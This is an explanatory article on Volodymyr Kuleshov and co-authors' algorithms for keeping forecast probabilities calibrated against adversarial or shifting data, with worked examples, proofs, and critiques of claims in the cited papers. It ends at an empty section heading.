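# Volodymyr Kuleshov's work on calibrated forecasts for changing and adversarial data

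## Calibration, and why it can fail when the data change

Volodymyr Kuleshov is a computer scientist at Cornell Tech who studies whether people can rely on the probabilities produced by machine-learning models. In 2017, he and Stefano Ermon of Stanford University published an algorithm that keeps such probabilities matched to how often events occur, even when an opponent picks the events. His later papers with Shachi Deshpande, Charles Marx and others extend the guarantee to forecasts of numbers.

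Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) use rain as an example in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*. If a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on 100 days of the year, it should rain on about 60 of them, and the same should hold for every other percentage the forecaster uses. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because no single day can confirm or refute a forecast of 60%.

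To measure it, suppose the forecaster chooses from the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. After T days, let $n_i$ be the number of days with the forecast i/N, and let $\rho_i$ be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by how often the forecaster used each value:

$$C_T=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\frac{n_i}{T}\left|\rho_i-\frac{i}{N}\right|$$

For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of rain on 40 out of 100 days and a 70% chance on the other 60. If it rains on 12 of the 40 days (30%) and 30 of the 60 (50%), the gaps between forecast and frequency are 0.1 and 0.2. Weighting each gap by its share of the days gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16. Many papers square the gaps before averaging, which here gives 0.028.

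### Ordinary recalibration

Many classifiers produce poor probabilities, or none at all. A support vector machine, for example, produces a score for how far a case lies from the boundary between two classes. Recalibration adjusts such a model's outputs to make them calibrated, usually by fitting a function from score to probability on past cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. The histogram method divides the scores into bins and reports the share of past cases in each bin that were positive. If a diagnostic model gave 200 past patients a score between 0.6 and 0.7 and 90 of them were ill, the next patient in that bin gets a probability of 45%.

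Each method estimates the probability of a positive outcome given the score. That estimate applies to the next patient only if the data are i.i.d., meaning that all patients, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, the error of the histogram estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n cases in the bin, and with 200 patients it is typically about 3.5 percentage points. If the odds of illness in the population then halve, while ill and healthy patients go on producing the same scores as before, the correct figure for the bin drops from 45% to 29%. The fitted function still returns 45%, and more data from the old period would reduce its random error without moving it toward 29%.

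Past forecasts can always be corrected after the fact. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a forecaster who predicted a 70% chance of rain on days when it rained 40% of the time. Replacing each 70% with 40% removes the error. But how often it rains on days with a given forecast may change, so a correction that fits the record today may not fit it next year. Frequent refitting helps when the change is slow, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

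Kuleshov's papers give several practical reasons to want calibrated forecasts. Kuleshov and Ermon describe a medical system that sees patients one at a time and assigns each a risk of disease. Seasonal outbreaks violate the i.i.d. assumption, yet a hospital might want to use the risks for planning, for example to bound the number of discharged patients who will return. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) adds the example of an electrical grid operator, who has forecasts of generation and demand and must judge the risk of each way of running the system. A probability also lets the operator apply knowledge that the model lacks.

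The same paper lists cases where forecasts alter later data, including financial forecasting, preventive medicine and predictive policing. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because of a high-risk forecast, so the illness never appears in the record. In security or regulation, someone may deliberately choose data to defeat the model. Marx and Kuleshov concede that most real data, such as the weather, are not adversarial. They value a worst-case guarantee because it spares users from making assumptions about the future that no one can check.

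Kuleshov and Ermon also call assessing uncertainty an important step towards safe and reliable machine learning. They acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation (award 1649208) and the Future of Life Institute (grant 2016-158687), a nonprofit that funds research on AI safety. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the first award as $90,000 to Stanford for the year from September 2016. The second is probably the $250,000 grant to Ermon described on the institute's page *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), which gives no grant number but matches in investigator and theme. Both projects concern better ways of computing probabilities inside a given model, and neither is mainly about calibration. The institute's page stresses that existing methods lack worst-case guarantees. In the institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*,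 Ermon illustrates the danger of inaccurate probabilities with a car that has a 0.1 chance of cutting into the lane. A system that computes 0.01 instead might make a fatal decision.

### Forecasting against an adversary

To drop the i.i.d. assumption, Kuleshov and his co-authors work in the online setting, where forecasts come one at a time. In round t the forecaster sees some features $x_t$ (a patient's record, today's air pressure), announces a probability $p_t$, and then learns the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 or 0. The outcomes need not come from a probability distribution, so calibration can only refer to frequencies in the observed outcomes. Whoever or whatever picks the outcomes is called the adversary, and is allowed to pick them to make the forecasts fail. A guarantee that holds against every adversary also holds under seasonal changes, feedback loops and bad luck.

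The task as stated is impossible. Suppose the forecaster follows a fixed rule, so that the adversary knows $p_t$ before choosing $y_t$. The adversary picks 0 whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 and picks 1 otherwise. The observed frequency is then 0 for every forecast value of at least 0.5 and 1 for every value below it, so the calibration error is at least one half, however long the game lasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, trace the argument to papers that Philip Dawid and David Oakes published in 1985. The sequence need not be complicated. Anyone who heard the forecast could predict the next outcome with certainty, but the forecaster cannot use that knowledge, because moving the forecast to the other side of 0.5 also changes the outcome.

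The forecaster can overcome this problem by randomising. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that drawing each forecast at random can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, on every sequence. The adversary may know the whole history and even the distribution from which the forecaster draws, but must fix the outcome without seeing the draw. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a 0.49 and a 0.51 chance of rain. The adversary can no longer send rain after the low forecast and sun after the high one, because it doesn't know which will be drawn, so over time it rains about equally often after each. If that frequency is near one half, both forecasts are close to it. If the adversary sends more rain, the frequency rises after both forecasts, and the forecaster switches to higher probabilities.

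*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof. It fixes the number of days and restricts the forecasts to multiples of 1/k. If the adversary had to announce its strategy, including any randomisation, before play began, the forecaster could compute each day's true chance of rain given the history and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough run, this would keep the expected squared calibration error below 1/k. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, neither player in a finite zero-sum game loses by having to commit first, provided both may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every adversary.

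The proof is no recipe, however. With eleven possible forecasts and only ten days there are 1,023 histories to plan for and $11^{1023}$ deterministic plans to mix. Nor can the forecaster compute the random distribution and announce its average. As Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, point out, that would be a deterministic rule again, and the adversary would win. (Deterministic forecasters can satisfy softer definitions of calibration, in which a tiny change of forecast cannot move a day wholly from one group to another.)

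### From low regret to calibration

Usable algorithms came from the study of regret, which is the loss of the forecasts made minus the loss of a comparison forecaster on the same data. External regret takes as its comparison the best single forecast, repeated every day. Internal regret is more demanding. For each pair of grid values, look only at the days on which the forecaster said i/N, and ask how much loss it would have saved by saying j/N on exactly those days. With the squared loss, the regret for the pair is

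$$R_{ij}=\sum_{t:\,p_t=i/N}\left[\left(y_t-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2-\left(y_t-\frac{j}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

and the internal regret is the largest of these numbers. In the rain example, the 60 forecasts of 70% cost 17.4 in squared loss, and forecasts of 50% would have cost 15. The regret is 2.4, which is exactly 60 times the squared gap of 0.04. For the 40 forecasts of 20%, switching to 30% would have saved 0.4, or 40 × 0.01. Add the two savings, divide by 100 days, and the result is 0.028, the squared calibration error.

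The match is no accident. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, expand the squares and obtain

$$R_{ij}=n_i\left[\left(\rho_i-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2-\left(\rho_i-\frac{j}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

Now choose j/N as the grid value nearest to the observed frequency. It lies within 1/N of $\rho_i$, so the second square is at most $1/N^2$, and the first square, the one that measures miscalibration, can be large only if the regret is large. Summing over the N + 1 grid values and dividing by T gives

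$$\text{squared calibration error}\;\le\;(N+1)\,\frac{R^{\text{int}}}{T}+\frac{N+1}{N^2}$$

where $R^{\text{int}}$ is the internal regret. If internal regret grows more slowly than T, the first term vanishes. The second is the price of the grid, about 0.01 for forecasts in whole percentages. (The full proof works with the probabilities of the draws, and then shows that the draws themselves stay close to them.)

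To keep internal regret low, the algorithm gives every pair of forecasts i/N and j/N a weight that grows with the accumulated regret $R_{ij}$. In each round, it solves a system of linear equations to find the probability of drawing each forecast. The solution makes the weighted probability flowing out of each i/N, towards values that would have done better, equal the weighted probability flowing in. The weighted sum of the new regrets is then zero whatever outcome the adversary picks, and total regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

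Calibration algorithms converge more slowly when they must protect against an adversary. Kuleshov and Ermon compare the histogram method's rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a rate of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon n}$ for an efficient online algorithm, where ε is the desired accuracy, and infer that calibration is harder online. According to *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026), the best algorithms built for the adversarial case still fail to adapt to i.i.d. data, so they don't converge faster even when the data are benign.

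### Why calibration alone is not enough

The link between regret and calibration also holds in reverse. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that any forecaster with a small squared calibration error must have small internal regret, and therefore does almost as well as the best constant forecast. But the best constant forecast can be poor even when the data are easy to predict. If rain and sun alternate forever (010101…), the best constant forecast is 0.5, and always forecasting 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Kuleshov and Ermon note that the classical algorithms would do this, because they use only past outcomes and cannot use other features that might help.

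Foster and Hart use the same sequence to separate two parts of forecasting skill. They group the days by forecast. The squared calibration error measures how far each group's forecast is from the group's average outcome, and refinement is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. The two add up to the mean squared error of the forecasts, known as the Brier score.

| Forecast on dry days / rainy days | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
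|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but still far more useful than the calibrated one above it, because all the cases to which it gives the same probability have the same outcome. Only the probabilities assigned to those groups need changing.

Calibration can be made stricter by requiring it separately on odd and even days, or on days that follow rain. Foster and Vohra call such requirements checking rules. Checking odd and even days separately rules out the constant forecast on 010101, but not on 00110011…, where half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy. In theory, a forecaster can satisfy every rule that a computer program could express. Kuleshov and Ermon object that the user has to specify the rules in advance, and that the framework does not explicitly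 allow for features. Their 2017 algorithm instead starts from an existing model, the baseline forecaster, and is meant to produce calibrated forecasts whose loss is almost as low as the baseline's.

That request makes sense only for a suitable measure of loss. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The squared loss $(y-q)^2$ for a report q qualifies: when the true probability is p, its expected value is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at q = p. So does the log loss,

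$$\ell_{\log}(y,q)=-\left[\,y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

which Kuleshov and Ermon print without the minus sign, an evident slip that would turn the penalty into a reward. The absolute loss |y − q| is not proper. With a true probability of 0.3, an honest report costs 0.42 on average and a report of 0 costs only 0.3, so a forecaster judged this way does better by denying that rain is possible.

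Every proper loss has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probability, but proper losses differ in how much they penalize other reports. In Ermon's example of the car with a 0.1 chance of cutting in, reporting 0.01 raises the expected squared loss from 0.090 to 0.098, an increase of 9%. The expected log loss, with natural logarithms, rises from 0.325 to 0.470, an increase of 44%, and grows without limit as the report approaches zero.

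## Recalibrating yes-or-no forecasts against an adversary

Kuleshov and Ermon call their task online recalibration. In each round the baseline forecaster sees the features and gives a probability $f_t$. The recalibration algorithm turns $f_t$ into its own forecast $p_t$, and then both learn the outcome. The baseline can be any model and may keep learning, because the algorithm uses nothing but its forecasts. For a chosen loss ℓ and tolerance ε, the algorithm must meet two conditions on every sequence of outcomes. Its calibration error must be at most ε in the long run, and so must its average extra loss:

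$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(y_t,p_t)-\ell(y_t,f_t)\bigr]\le\epsilon$$

Both conditions must hold with probability one over the algorithm's own random draws. Either is easy to meet alone, because copying the baseline preserves its accuracy and a calibration subroutine that ignores the baseline is calibrated.

### One subroutine per bucket

The algorithm divides the interval from 0 to 1 into M equal buckets and starts a separate calibration subroutine in each. When a baseline forecast arrives, the algorithm finds its bucket, outputs the forecast from that bucket's subroutine, and later passes the outcome to that subroutine alone. Each subroutine receives only the past outcomes in its bucket, not the baseline forecasts themselves, so the baseline only sorts the rounds into groups.

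This is the histogram method with a randomising subroutine in place of the average of past outcomes in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, credit Kuleshov and Ermon with first proposing this combination of binning and randomising on top of an existing forecaster.

Kuleshov and Ermon's first experiment shows the benefit of sorting rounds by the baseline's forecast. The outcomes are fair coin tosses, and the baseline forecasts 0.3 before every 0 and 0.7 before every 1. These forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly, but each is 0.3 away from the observed frequency, which gives a squared loss of 0.09. With ten buckets, every round with outcome 0 lands in one bucket and every round with outcome 1 in another. The first bucket's subroutine receives only 0s, so it has to move its forecasts towards 0 to be calibrated, while the second's moves towards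 1, and the loss falls towards zero. A single subroutine without the baseline receives only the coin tosses, so its forecasts stay near 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Both methods reached a low calibration error after about 300 rounds.

Here recalibration improves on the baseline, which is more than the guarantee requires, but it can also destroy information. Suppose the baseline forecast 0.62 before every 0 and 0.68 before every 1. With ten buckets, both forecasts would fall in the same one, where the outcomes would look like coin tosses and the subroutine would forecast about 0.5. Someone who knew the baseline's pattern could predict every outcome from its forecasts, but not from the recalibrated ones. The guarantee would still hold, because squared loss would rise only from 0.243 to 0.25.

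### Why the baseline's accuracy survives

The proof starts inside one bucket. Take the rounds on which its subroutine forecast some value p, and let ρ be the fraction of them with outcome 1. Had the subroutine said q on those rounds, its average loss would have been

$$L(\rho,q)=\rho\,\ell(1,q)+(1-\rho)\,\ell(0,q)$$

If ρ equals p, no other q can do better, because the loss is proper. If ρ differs from p and the loss lies between 0 and B, replacing ρ by p changes the average by at most $B|\rho-p|$. Making the replacement and then undoing it gives

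$$L(\rho,p)\le L(p,p)+B|\rho-p|\le L(p,q)+B|\rho-p|\le L(\rho,q)+2B|\rho-p|$$

The subroutine could therefore have reduced its loss by at most $2B|\rho-p|$ per round by switching from p to q. Averaged over all the values it forecast, its loss exceeds that of any constant forecast by at most 2B times its calibration error. This extends the link between calibration and low internal regret from the squared loss to every bounded proper loss.

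We next compare the subroutine with one constant forecast, the lower edge of its bucket. The baseline's forecasts in that bucket all lie within 1/M of this edge. If the loss varies by at most B/M across a bucket, always forecasting the edge does almost as well as the baseline.

It remains to combine the buckets. Let bucket j receive $T_j$ of the T rounds, and let its subroutine have a calibration error of at most $R_{T_j}+\epsilon$, where the first part vanishes as $T_j$ grows. With at least 1/ε buckets, the average extra loss is at most

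$$2B\sum_{j}\frac{T_j}{T}R_{T_j}+3B\epsilon$$

A bucket with few visits may stay badly calibrated, but its weight $T_j/T$ is then small. (Kuleshov and Ermon's bound has the larger factor NB in front of the sum, where 1/N is the spacing of the forecasts. The limit is the same.)

Combining the buckets also preserves calibration. Forecasts of 60% may come from subroutines in several buckets, and the overall frequency of the event after those forecasts is a weighted average of the frequencies in each bucket. The overall gap between forecast and frequency therefore can't exceed the weighted average of the gaps in each bucket, and may be smaller. For example, if it rains on 50 of 100 days with a 60% forecast in one bucket and on 70 of 100 in another, each bucket is off by 10 percentage points, but the combined frequency is 60%.

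Kuleshov and Ermon bring the extra loss down to ε by running subroutines calibrated to within ε/3B and using at least 3B/ε buckets. For the squared loss, B = 2 is large enough, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 120 buckets.

### Why the loss must be proper

The proof uses properness once, in the step from L(p,p) to L(p,q), and that step fails under the absolute loss. Kuleshov and Ermon give the example of the repeating sequence 001001…, on which a constant forecast of 1/3 is calibrated. Its loss is 1/3 on each 0 and 2/3 on each 1, an average of 4/9, while a baseline that always predicts 0 has an average loss of only 1/3.

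Their claim that a calibrated forecaster must converge to 1/3 here isn't quite right, because a forecaster that spotted the pattern could predict 0, 0, 1 and be both calibrated and perfect. The argument does hold if each outcome is independently 1 with probability 1/3, a version they mention for ordinary recalibration. The outcomes are then unpredictable, so a calibrated forecaster has to stay close to 1/3. A forecast of q has an expected absolute loss of 1/3 + q/3. If the calibration error is at most ε, the average forecast is at least 1/3 − ε, and the extra loss over the baseline is at least 1/9 − ε/3. This exceeds ε whenever ε is below 1/12, so the task is impossible.

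The same construction works for every improper loss. By definition, such a loss has some true probability p for which reporting another value q gives a lower expected loss than reporting p. If outcomes are drawn with probability p and the baseline always reports q, no calibrated forecaster can match the baseline's loss. Kuleshov and Ermon conclude that no algorithm can recalibrate to every tolerance under an improper loss, and the result applies to Platt scaling as well as online methods. A team that judges its models by mean absolute error may therefore find that recalibration makes them score worse.

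Some useful losses need extra care. The misclassification loss, which counts forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5, jumps at 0.5, but it is constant within each bucket if 0.5 is a bucket edge. The log loss has no upper bound. Kuleshov and Ermon require it to be finite at the baseline's forecasts, but their proof also assumes that the loss is bounded at every value the subroutines can output, so the grid must exclude 0 and 1.

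### Speed and memory

Kuleshov and Ermon consider two kinds of subroutine, one that minimises internal regret and one that uses Blackwell approachability, a theorem about steering the average of a vector of payoffs into a target set. The table gives their figures up to constant factors, and its last row follows from the row above it.

| | Internal regret | Blackwell approachability |
|---|---|---|
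| Time per round | $1/\epsilon$ | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Memory | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Calibration error in excess of ε | $1/(\epsilon^{3/2}\sqrt T)$ | $1/(\epsilon\sqrt T)$ |
| Rounds until that excess is ε | $1/\epsilon^5$ | $1/\epsilon^4$ |

The exponent is 4 because the recalibration algorithm has about 1/ε buckets, and each needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds of its own. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, uses the minimax theorem to prove that a single forecaster can reach a calibration error of ε in about that many rounds. For ε = 0.1, the total is on the order of 10,000 rounds with approachability and 100,000 with internal regret. The algorithm stores only tens of thousands of numbers even at ε = 0.01, and its running time per round doesn't grow with the number of buckets because only one subroutine acts in each round. Later methods need far fewer rounds. Hu, Tian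 and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, report that the 2017 algorithm needs $1/\epsilon^8$ rounds for an extra loss of ε², while the optimal number is $1/\epsilon^3$.

### What the adversary may see

In their second simulation, Kuleshov and Ermon let an adversary set the outcome to 0 if $p_t$ was above 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. The baseline predicted 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The algorithm soon produced calibrated forecasts, though not very accurate ones, and behaved much like a single subroutine without a baseline.

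The $p_t$ in the rule must be the expected forecast, which is the average of the distribution the algorithm draws from. If $p_t$ were the number that the algorithm draws and announces, this result would be impossible. The rule would then be essentially the one that defeats every deterministic forecaster, and randomising wouldn't help because the adversary waits for the draw.

The adversary then has to pick the same outcome whichever forecast the algorithm draws, so randomising works as it did with forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. If the algorithm draws 0.4 or 0.6, the outcome after each forecast is 1 about half the time in the long run, so each is off by about 0.1. A finer grid reduces the error but can't remove it. In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) proves that an adversary who sees only the distribution can raise the error back to a quarter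 of the grid spacing again and again.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare the situation to a two-person zero-sum game, where an optimal mixed strategy stops being optimal if the opponent knows which move it has produced. Later authors include this restriction in the problem definition. Hu and colleagues let the baseline's forecast and the outcome depend on everything in earlier rounds, but not on the current $p_t$. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, assume that the baseline cannot anticipate the algorithm's future coin tosses. Kuleshov and Ermon's protocol puts the forecast before the outcome but doesn't specify how much of the forecast the adversary sees.

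This limits the kinds of feedback the guarantee covers. Past forecasts may influence today's patients in any way. But if a doctor treats a patient because of today's risk forecast, the outcome depends on the draw, and the guarantee no longer applies. The later framework of Marx and Kuleshov lets the adversary see the forecast but requires a smoothed definition of calibration.

### Tests on real data

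Kuleshov and Ermon also recalibrated two real systems, using the internal-regret subroutine. The first was a question-answering program by Jonathan Berant and Percy Liang, tested on the Free917 dataset. They trained it on 641 questions, then ran the recalibration algorithm once over those questions and once over the 276 test questions, to simulate a deployed system that keeps learning from user feedback. The program's raw probabilities were poorly calibrated below 0.9. The recalibrated probabilities were better calibrated, and their squared loss was close to the original.

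The second task was to predict type 1 diabetes from 447,221 genetic variants in 3,443 people, of whom 1,963 had the disease. The baseline was a support vector machine that learned from one person at a time. Kuleshov and Ermon turned its score $s_t$ into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula $(s_t+m_t)/2m_t$, where $m_t$ is the largest absolute score so far, so a case on the boundary between the classes gets 0.5. These numbers were badly calibrated outside the range 0.4 to 0.6, and recalibration made them almost perfectly calibrated by the end. The recalibrated forecasts had a lower calibration error than the baseline throughout, and their squared loss came to within 0.01 of the baseline's.

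Kuleshov and Ermon didn't measure the effect of a shift in either experiment, though the Free917 run moved from questions the program had trained on to new ones, and the diabetes baseline changed as it learned. They also compared the results only with the raw scores, not with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, so the tests don't show whether the online method beats ordinary recalibration on such data. The tests don't check the worst-case bound either, which requires roughly 100,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, while these runs had 917 and 3,443. They show that the method can work on ordinary data long before the bound applies. The evidence that it is robust to change comes from the proof and the simulated adversary.

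### More than two classes

With K classes, a forecast is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. Kuleshov and Ermon divide the space of such lists into small cells and run a K-class subroutine in each. They give a running time of $1/\epsilon^K$ per round and memory use of $1/\epsilon^{2K}$. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, that means storing about $10^{20}$ numbers. They write that the exponential dependence on K is unavoidable because calibration is PPAD-hard, citing Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012). The theorem in that paper is much narrower than this claim.

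Hazan and Kakade's result concerns the total computing time that calibration takes, not the number of rounds. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone. Most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved in polynomial time. The proof uses a calibration algorithm to find an equilibrium. The algorithm forecasts the players' joint move, and each player makes a slightly smoothed best reply to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the players are replying to what actually happens, so their play is close to an equilibrium. A calibration method whose total time was polynomial in both K and 1/ε would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

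In this construction the players respond to the announced forecast, which is allowed under weak calibration, the smoothed definition that deterministic forecasters can satisfy. The proof doesn't apply to the randomised forecasters of the 2017 paper, because they only have to withstand opponents who don't see the random draw. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, likewise notes that the hardness result depends on determinism and applies when ε shrinks as the number of classes grows. The hardness result therefore leaves open how many rounds a randomised forecaster needs at a fixed accuracy.

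Peng showed that a forecaster can become calibrated to within ε after $K^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ days, where K is the number of classes and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε, this is polynomial in K. Earlier methods needed about $(1/\epsilon)^K$ days because they worked on a grid over all possible forecasts. Peng's forecaster keeps about $\log(K)/\epsilon^2$ simple sub-forecasters and picks one at random each day. Each uses as its forecast the class frequencies from a recent stretch of time, and the stretches range from very short to very long. A long stretch gives poor forecasts if the frequencies change within it, but then its shorter parts are more predictable than the whole. Predictability, measured by entropy, can improve only so far, so the forecasts can be poor on only a few time scales. The method needs very little computation per day.

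Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, lowered the exponent to the order of 1/ε, using averages that give older outcomes less weight. Some exponential dependence on the accuracy remains, because Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, prove that with enough classes, any method needs a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε.

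To get a feel for the formulas, set ε = 0.1 and all unknown constants and logarithmic factors to 1. The results show only how the number of rounds grows with K:

| Classes | Grid methods | Peng | Fishelson and Mohri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{200}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{1000}$ | $10^{300}$ | $10^{30}$ |

The 2017 claim was therefore too strong for calibration at a fixed accuracy, although none of these worst-case bounds is practical. Recalibration must also match a baseline, whereas the new methods forecast only from past outcomes. Using one of them inside the 2017 algorithm would reduce the computation for each subroutine, but the algorithm would still need a separate subroutine for each cell of baseline forecasts, and the number of cells is exponential in K. As a practical alternative, Kuleshov and Ermon suggest treating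 each class as its own yes-or-no question. This takes only K runs of the two-class algorithm, but it calibrates each probability separately, so the K results may not add up to one.

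## Extending the guarantee to forecasts of numbers

A forecast of a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, can take the form of a cumulative distribution function (CDF). For every value z, the CDF forecast F gives the probability F(z) that the outcome is at or below z. Read in reverse, it gives quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call such forecasts calibrated if outcomes fall at or below the p-quantile a fraction p of the time, for every p:

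$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{F_t(y_t)\le p\}\;\to\;p$$

Here $F_t(y_t)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. It is 0.5 if the outcome lands on the median and close to 1 if the outcome is far higher than expected.

Their method recalibrates any model by counting these positions on past cases. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell at or below the stated 95% quantile, the method relabels that value as the 80% quantile. Doing this at every level gives a function R, which they fit with isotonic regression, and the new forecast is R(F(z)). In tests on eight public datasets from the UCI repository, recalibration lowered the calibration error of a neural network on all eight and that of Bayesian linear regression on six. In a simulation of grocery ordering, ordering from recalibrated demand forecasts earned an average of $61,690 per store, compared with $60,894 and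 $60,082 for two other methods of estimating uncertainty.

The function R is an estimate from past data, so its guarantee assumes i.i.d. data. Kuleshov and colleagues note that a recalibrated median can become worse after the data distribution shifts.

### An online version

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2025), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, replace the fitted function with M calibration subroutines. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2023) had posted the first version as *Online Calibrated Regression for Adversarially Robust Forecasting*. The algorithm divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into M buckets, as in the 2017 method, and repeats three steps:

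1. The baseline forecaster issues a CDF forecast $F_t$.
2. For each value z, the algorithm finds the bucket that contains $F_t(z)$ and replaces that probability with the output of the bucket's subroutine. The results form the new forecast $G_t$.
3. After seeing $y_t$, the algorithm tells every subroutine whether the outcome fell at or below its level. The j-th subroutine receives a 1 if $F_t(y_t)\le j/M$ and a 0 otherwise.

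If there are ten buckets and the outcome falls at the 37% point of the baseline's forecast, subroutines 4 to 10 receive a 1 and the first three receive a 0. Each subroutine thus estimates how often outcomes fall below one of the baseline's quantiles, which R records in the 2018 method. Every subroutine is updated in every round, whereas only one was in the 2017 method, so the computation per round grows with M. The M random outputs may not rise with j, so $G_t$ may not be a proper CDF, and Deshpande and colleagues call it "CDF-like".

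They measure accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper loss for CDF forecasts:

$$\ell_{\text{CRPS}}(y,F)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

At each z, the integrand is the squared loss for predicting whether the outcome is at most z. A forecast that puts all its probability on 8 has a CRPS of 2 if the outcome is 10, the same as its absolute error. A forecast spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a CRPS of 1/12 if the outcome is 0.5 and 1/3 if it is 1.

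The paper makes two claims for outcomes in a range of length B. The first is that $G_t$ is calibrated at every fixed value y, meaning that among the rounds in which the stated probability of $y_t\le y$ was p, the event happened in about a fraction p of them. The second is that the average CRPS of $G_t$ exceeds the baseline's by at most ε in the long run. The proofs in the June 2024 version don't establish either claim in general, and both claims have counterexamples.

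### Marginal and conditional calibration

Suppose the baseline's forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In odd rounds the forecast is centred at 0 and the outcome is 1, and in even rounds the forecast is centred at 10 and the outcome is 9.

| Rounds | Centre of baseline | Outcome | Outcome's position in baseline | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0 | 1 | 84% | −1 or 1, each 50% |
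| Even | 10 | 9 | 16% | 9 or 11, each 50% |

The outcome falls below the baseline's median in half of the rounds, so the median looks right overall. Yet it is too low in every odd round and too high in every even one. The subroutines for levels between 16% and 84% receive 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the classical ones settle near 0.5. With fine buckets, this gives the forecasts in the last column. They have the right spread, and the CRPS falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but anyone who knew which kind of round it was could still predict the outcome exactly. (If coin tosses decided the kind of round, no subroutine could do better, because none of them sees the baseline's forecast.)

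At y = 0, the recalibrated forecast gives the event $y_t\le 0$ a probability of about 50% in odd rounds, but the event never happens. In even rounds the stated probability is about 0, which is correct. The calibration error at this value is therefore 0.25, however long the game lasts. The same problem breaks another theorem in the paper, which states that the average stated probability of any interval will match how often outcomes land there. For the interval from −5 to 0, the average is 25% and the observed frequency is 0.

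The proof averages over the wrong rounds. A subroutine's calibration is an average over all the rounds in which it learned, here every round, but the proof applies that average to only the rounds in which $F_t(y)$ fell in the subroutine's bucket. This was valid in 2017, when a subroutine ran only in its own rounds.

Calibration does hold at each of the baseline's levels. In the rounds when the j-th subroutine outputs p, the outcome is at or below the baseline's j/M quantile about a fraction p of the time, against any adversary who doesn't see the random draws. If the outputs stabilize, outcomes also fall below the recalibrated 90% quantile 90% of the time. If they keep changing, each subroutine's calibration doesn't guarantee this, because different subroutines may supply the 90% quantile in different rounds.

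In their discussion, Deshpande and colleagues themselves call their goal marginal calibration, meaning that frequencies are correct over all rounds together. Conditional calibration requires them to be correct separately for each stated probability, as in the yes-or-no case. Their formula at a fixed y is conditional in this sense, so the discussion describes the algorithm better than the formula does. (The 2018 paper uses "marginal calibration" for another property, a match between the average forecast and the overall distribution of outcomes, and rejects it as too weak.)

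### When accuracy survives

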